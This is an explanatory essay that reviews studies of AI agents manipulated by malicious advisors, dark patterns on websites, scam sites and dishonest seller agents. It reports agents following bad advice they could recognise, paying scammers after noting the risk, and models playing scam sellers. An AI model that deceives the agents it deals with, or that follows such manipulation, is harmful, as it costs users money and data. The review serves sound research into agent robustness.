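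Rechecking is a good defense when the model can do it, but social pressure can still override it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), other models took the place of the user. Their unanimous agreement on a wrong answer increased harmful changes of mind much more than unanimous agreement on a right answer increased helpful ones. Asking for more reasoning did not reliably fix the imbalance. DeepSeek's figure fell from 1.57 when it was asked to double-check to 0.68 when the user simply disagreed, which suggests something similar. The model seems to have accepted a claim backed only by the user's word over a judgment it could have made itself, which is a failure of vigilance even though no motive was involved.

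Some evidence suggests that models consider who is speaking. Ma, Zou and colleagues presented the same reference text either as a note or as something the user thinks. All four models corrected fewer of their errors when the text was presented as the user's view, by 7 to 15 percentage points. That is reasonable if the user's knowledge is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the models consider what the user wants.

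A test of intent might compare two cases in which a student uses identical words to dispute the same mark, once on her own exam and once on a sample exam that doesn't count. The dispute should depend on something the model can't work out for itself, such as what a teacher said in class. A vigilant model would give the student's word somewhat less weight when the exam is her own, and that difference could only come from her motive. Experiments with malicious advisors come closer to this test, because the advisor has an aim to hide.

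## Agents advised by someone with a hidden aim

In *Under the Influence*, Sasha Robinson and colleagues pair an AI agent with an advisor without telling the agent the advisor's aim. The advisor knows the right answer, and either helps the agent reach it or tries to talk the agent out of it. The first version of the study, from February 2026, used a puzzle game. A rewritten version from October uses tasks closer to what agents do for real users.

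Six recent models did far worse with a malicious advisor than with no advisor, although they could often tell that the advised action was bad when they rated it separately. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust. They have good evidence that the models fail but weaker evidence of why, and a larger experiment with scam websites suggests a different cause.

### Links, second-hand deals and code changes

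In the web navigation task, the agent looks for a safe, free demo of the video game *Elden Ring* by choosing one link after another. It fails if it installs a virus or runs out of moves. In the shopping task, it picks the best of several second-hand listings, some of them too good to be true. In the coding task, it chooses which of several proposed changes to add to a program while keeping the program safe.

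OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a sentence or two of advice for each decision. The agent was told only that it would see "what another player thinks you should do".

The malicious advice could sound protective. In one example, the helpful advisor recommended a link because its description matched the real game. The malicious advisor wrote that the same link "screams warez bait" (warez is pirated software) and steered the agent toward a download portal that it said looked vetted. This advice might persuade an agent that is wary of viruses.

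The table shows how often the models succeeded, and how they rated the advised actions when they saw them without the advice.

| Task | No advice | Malicious advice | Helpful advice | Rating of malicious advice | Rating of helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 tasks) | 79% | 29% | 83% | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| Code changes (10 tasks) | 67% | 41% | 98% | −0.32 | +0.92 |
| Second-hand purchases (10 tasks) | 68% | 22% | 92% | −0.48 | +0.65 |
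| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% | −0.47 | +0.54 |

On average, malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. The harm varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.8 losing 75 points on web navigation but only 10 on code. There were only four navigation tasks, so a 75-point drop amounts to three tasks, and one model's score on one kind of task is weak evidence. The overall pattern is much better supported, because malicious advice lowered success in all 18 combinations of model and task.

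### Rating the action without the advice

Each model received only the action that the advisor had recommended, such as going to a particular page, and rated it from −1 (leads to a virus or wastes the path) to +1 (leads safely toward the goal). All six models rated the helpful advisor's actions well above the malicious advisor's. They could therefore often tell good advice from bad, but they still followed the bad advice.

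The ratings were lowest in web navigation, where even the right links averaged only +0.05. These low ratings may have reflected good judgment. Grok 4.5 at first refused to continue, objecting that the links led to pirated copies and that the game had no official demo. It continued once the researchers told it that the task was a game.

Being better at telling good advice from bad did not reliably protect a model from malicious advisors. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the widest gap between its ratings of good and bad advice, and it also succeeded most often with a malicious advisor, 47% of the time. But Grok 4.5 had the second-widest gap and Opus 4.8 the narrowest, and both succeeded 30% of the time.

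### Trusting the advisor less after bad advice

Robinson and colleagues propose a method that makes an agent use its own ratings. For each piece of advice, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It reduces the message to a bare action, such as "go to page 28", leaving out the advisor's reasons.
2. It rates that action from −1 to +1 in a separate query that does not contain the advice.
3. It raises or lowers its trust in the advisor, a number between 0 and 1, according to the rating.
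4. It compares this trust with its own competence, meaning how often it succeeds without advice. If trust is higher, it takes the advised action. Otherwise it ignores the advisor and decides for itself.

Suppose trust stands at 0.5 and the agent rates the advised action −0.6. On trust's scale from 0 to 1, that rating corresponds to 0.2, so trust should fall toward 0.2. How far it falls depends on a step size, here 0.5, and on how strong the rating is. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so trust covers 30% of the distance:

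new trust = 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time by itself would then disregard the advice.

The researchers compared this method with a simple warning that the recommendation "can either be helpful or manipulative" and that the agent should follow it only if it seemed correct. Under malicious advice, the method raised success by 36.4 points, compared with 18.1 for the warning. Under helpful advice, the method lowered success by 17.2 points and the warning lowered it by 15.6.

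| Approach | Success with malicious advisors | Success with helpful advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without a safeguard | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Trust method | 67% | 74% |
| No advisor | 71% | 71% |

These gains look less impressive beside the last row, because an agent using the trust method did about as well as one with no advisor. On these averages, an agent should follow all advice if fewer than about 32% of advisors are malicious, and ignore all advice if more than about 39% are. The warning is never the best choice, and the trust method is best only between those two figures, by less than one percentage point.

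The method might work better over a long relationship, where trust has time to grow or collapse, or with an agent that needs more help. It also depends on the agent knowing how often it is right. When the researchers replaced measured competence with a fixed threshold of 0.2, agents followed almost all the malicious advice and succeeded 1% of the time. This is unsurprising, because even the worst possible rating would lower trust only from 0.5 to 0.25 in one step, which is still above the threshold.

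With a fixed bar of 0.5, an agent whose trust starts at 0.5 would take an action only if it rated the action above zero. Under malicious advice, agents succeeded 53% of the time with this bar and 31% without a safeguard. Without an advisor, they succeeded 71% of the time. As a rough estimate, a little over half of the drop from 71% to 31% seems to come from models not using judgments they could make, and the rest from models approving bad actions.

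### Trust or persuasion

"Naive trust" implies that the agents deferred to the advisor without weighing what it said. The ratings don't establish this, because an agent giving a rating considers one action instead of comparing several, and does so without seeing the advisor's arguments. A model could rate a link poorly when it sees the link alone, then favor it after reading a plausible case against the alternatives. That would be a failure to judge arguments rather than trust in the advisor. Giving agents the recommendation without reasons would help separate the two. If it misled them just as often, trust would be the better explanation.

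Some of the arguments were also quite good. In one coding task, a program returns users to their previous page after they log in, and must not send them to another site. The researchers say the right choice is a change that rejects any address naming a site. The malicious advisor objected that this check would miss addresses written with backslashes, which some programs read as ordinary slashes. Web browsers do read them that way, so a careful programmer would check the objection before approving the change.

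The agents also had some reason to trust the advisor. It knew the answer, and when it was honest, following its advice raised success from 71% to 91%. The task's instructions introduced the advisor, so an agent could reasonably infer that whoever set the task thought the advice was useful. It is reasonable to trust such a source at first, but a mistake to keep trusting it after it recommends something that looks dangerous.

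The agents also had to reply with a single letter or number, so they could not ask the advisor a question or look for confirmation. This may matter, because in *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had models try to extract resources from one another in a negotiation and found that asking for verification was a better defense than outright refusal.

The experiment shows less about whether agents recognize an advisor's aim than its design suggests, because it tests vigilance toward the content of the advice and the advisor's record rather than the advisor's motives. The ratings concern the action, and the trust method treats an honest advisor who is often wrong the same as a liar. The rational model of paid advice starts from what the speaker wants, but the agent here never has to consider why anyone would steer it toward a virus.

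### Skill at the task and resistance to bad advice

The October results give little evidence that models that are better at a task are harder to mislead about it. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, success without advice correlated only 0.28 with success under malicious advice, and the correlation becomes slightly negative (−0.15) if one case, Gemini 3.6 Flash in web navigation, is left out. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, and most of the models had similar success rates without advice, which would hide one.

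The February version has a clearer example using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The player can't pull a box, so one that ends up in a corner may be stuck. Five models took turns as player and advisor on ten puzzles. Without advice, GPT-5 solved every puzzle and Grok 4 Fast solved 98%. With malicious advisors, GPT-5 still solved 44 of 50 games (88%), while Grok solved 12 (24%). Grok could solve nearly all the puzzles on its own, so it can't have followed the advice because it was unable to find a solution.

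A warning that the advice might be manipulative raised GPT-5's total to 49 and Grok's to about 22. It helped Gemini 2.5 Pro much more. On a scale of vigilance from −1 to 1, Gemini went from 0.03 to 0.63. Robinson and colleagues calculate this score as

vigilance = (games in which the player handled advice well − games in which it handled advice badly) / (games in which advice could have made a difference)

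A player handles advice well if it solves a puzzle despite a malicious advisor, or if it solves a puzzle with a helpful advisor after failing it alone. The researchers designed the score so that a player could not do well by ignoring all advice, but a player that can solve every puzzle alone would score a perfect 1 that way. GPT-5 solved every puzzle alone, so helpful advice could not improve its results, and its score of 0.76 reflects only its resistance to bad advice.

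Resistance also varies by task. When the researchers repeated Sokoban with the newer models, malicious advice lowered success by an average of 20 points. It didn't lower Opus 4.8's success at all, although the same model lost three of its four web navigation tasks.

A model's skill at misleading others also seems to be a poor guide to how well it resists being misled. Sakhawat and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.33) between models' skill at persuading and at resisting persuasion. In February's experiment, GPT-5 was both the most persuasive advisor and the most vigilant player, as one would expect if both roles require the same understanding of other minds, but the experiment included only five models, too few to establish a pattern.

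### Websites designed to mislead

An agent can encounter a hidden aim without an advisor, since website owners may design pages to benefit themselves at visitors' expense. These design features, known as dark patterns, include fake countdown timers, preselected premium shipping and questions worded to be misread. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested their effect on agents with 600 generated tasks and 100 more on archived copies of real websites.

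The agents ran on models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The dark patterns worked on them in 60% to 79% of the generated tasks, compared with 31% for people. In versions of the same tasks without the dark pattern, the agents never did what its designer wanted. The researchers used an agent's attempts to make the generated dark patterns harder to resist, which may have made them unusually effective against agents. But the gap was nearly as wide on the archived sites, where the dark patterns worked 55% to 71% of the time on agents and 33% on people.

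More capable models often did worse. In one Qwen family, dark patterns worked on 39% of tasks for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could use up to 16,384 reasoning tokens instead of 256, the dark patterns' success rate rose from 38% to 71%. OpenAI's o3 showed no such trend.

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that capability makes agents more vulnerable. Part of the increase is probably because more capable agents get stuck less often, and an agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy the unwanted shipping. The larger Qwen model completed the user's task 39% of the time, compared with 12% for the smaller one, and Gemini's completion rate rose from 16% to 27% with more reasoning. With little reasoning, Gemini neither completed the task nor fell for the trick in nearly half its attempts.

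Still, longer reasoning can also do harm. In one task, the user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged visitors to get Air Fryer B before it disappeared. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different air fryer. With a large budget, it closed the pop-up but later reasoned that it might be a "clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought B.

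*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) measured how dark patterns affect agents' performance. *Don't Click That* (2026) reports that a single dark pattern diverted agents in 41% of the tasks in that study, and that stronger agents were more susceptible. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that more reasoning can make agents more susceptible to some nudges, and suggests that reasoning alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

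Noticing a trick doesn't always help an agent avoid it. One site asked, "Do you oppose not allowing us to share your personal information with third parties?" The agent didn't trust the site and recognized the double negative as deceptive. It wanted to refuse, and it worked out that opposing "not allowing" means allowing, but it then made a logical error and answered yes.

Cuvin and colleagues also gave agents definitions and examples of dark patterns and told them to avoid these, which reduced the patterns' effectiveness by an average of 12%. Having a second model point out the suspect element on each page reduced their effectiveness by 29%. Both defenses worked best against visible pressure, such as fake scarcity, and less well where the agent had to take several steps to get around an obstacle.

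### Scams that agents recognize

Dark patterns mostly take some of a visitor's money or privacy, but scam sites exist only to steal. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and 53 legitimate ones. (They are not the Wu and Liu who tested sponsored YouTube segments.) Agents running on six recent models received ordinary requests, such as booking a rental or withdrawing a bonus. Each scam site showed a sign of the fraud before the agent could pay or hand over information.

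The agents went through with 11% to 35% of the scams, depending on the model. When the researchers asked them in a separate test whether each site was legitimate or a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had fooled them earlier. No model labeled more than 9% of the legitimate sites as scams, so the agents weren't simply calling every site a scam.

The direct question may have prompted that judgment, but what the agents wrote during the tasks is better evidence. In 220 of the 492 cases where an agent fell for a scam, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent noted that a site demanded 200 rubles to release a 100-ruble withdrawal, and wrote that it would proceed. Another accepted an investment plan that promised an 8,000% return in 450 days.

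When agents voiced a concern and proceeded anyway, they usually cited the user's request to justify it (317 of 354 cases), so trust in the scammer doesn't explain these cases well. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay any fee below it. Agents that stopped often read similar requests more narrowly, pointing out that the user hadn't agreed to the site's terms. The models' explanations may not be the real causes, but they suggest that the agents that proceeded recognized the danger and treated the decision as the user's.

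The effect of a warning fits this account. The researchers added one sentence to the user's request saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying. Three models had been falling for about a quarter of the scams, and the warning lowered that rate by 24 percentage points, while they completed only 3 points fewer of the legitimate tasks. Telling the models that the payments were real and irreversible changed almost nothing. The warning makes clear that the user would rather leave the task unfinished than be scammed, though it might also work by reminding the agent to look for fraud.

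This warning worked far better than the one Robinson and colleagues gave, which lowered performance under helpful advice almost as much as it raised it under malicious advice. This may be because a 200-ruble fee for a 100-ruble payout is suspicious once someone thinks to check, whereas the malicious advisor argued for a bad link or code change in much the same way as the helpful advisor argued for a good one.

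The agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Giving a password to an unfamiliar site is nearly always wrong, so an agent can follow a simple rule against it, just as the customer-service agents could rely on a rule about verification codes. Payments require judgment because the user has often asked the agent to make one.

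The comparison is limited because the researchers had to add the decisive sign of fraud to about half the scam sites, there were no human participants, and the fake trust badges appeared only on the scam sites. Nearly half of the successful detections came before the decisive sign appeared on screen, so some agents may have stopped because of a general impression.

### Models that sell to other models

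An agent may also deal with a dishonest agent. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play both buyer and seller in a common marketplace scam. The seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. In the conversations where the seller went along with the scam, the buyer paid 73% of the time.

That figure is a poor measure of gullibility because the buyers' instructions largely determined when they would pay. One buyer was told that it didn't need much convincing. The guarded buyer, which paid only 21% of the time, was told to go ahead if the seller seemed to be someone who could be found, and some sellers invented a name or phone number to meet that condition. Each model also played both buyer and seller, so a high rate could come from a skilled seller or a careless buyer.

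A model can mistake an honest warning for an attack. Web pages and messages can contain instructions planted to take control of an agent, and a standard defense is to train models to disregard instructions from such sources. Meta's Muse Spark sometimes stopped playing the seller and warned the buyer that the offer looked like a scam. In 35 conversations, the buyer, played by the same model, reasoned that such a warning was an attack of this kind. In one of them, the seller then disowned its warning and offered to split the fee, and the buyer paid.
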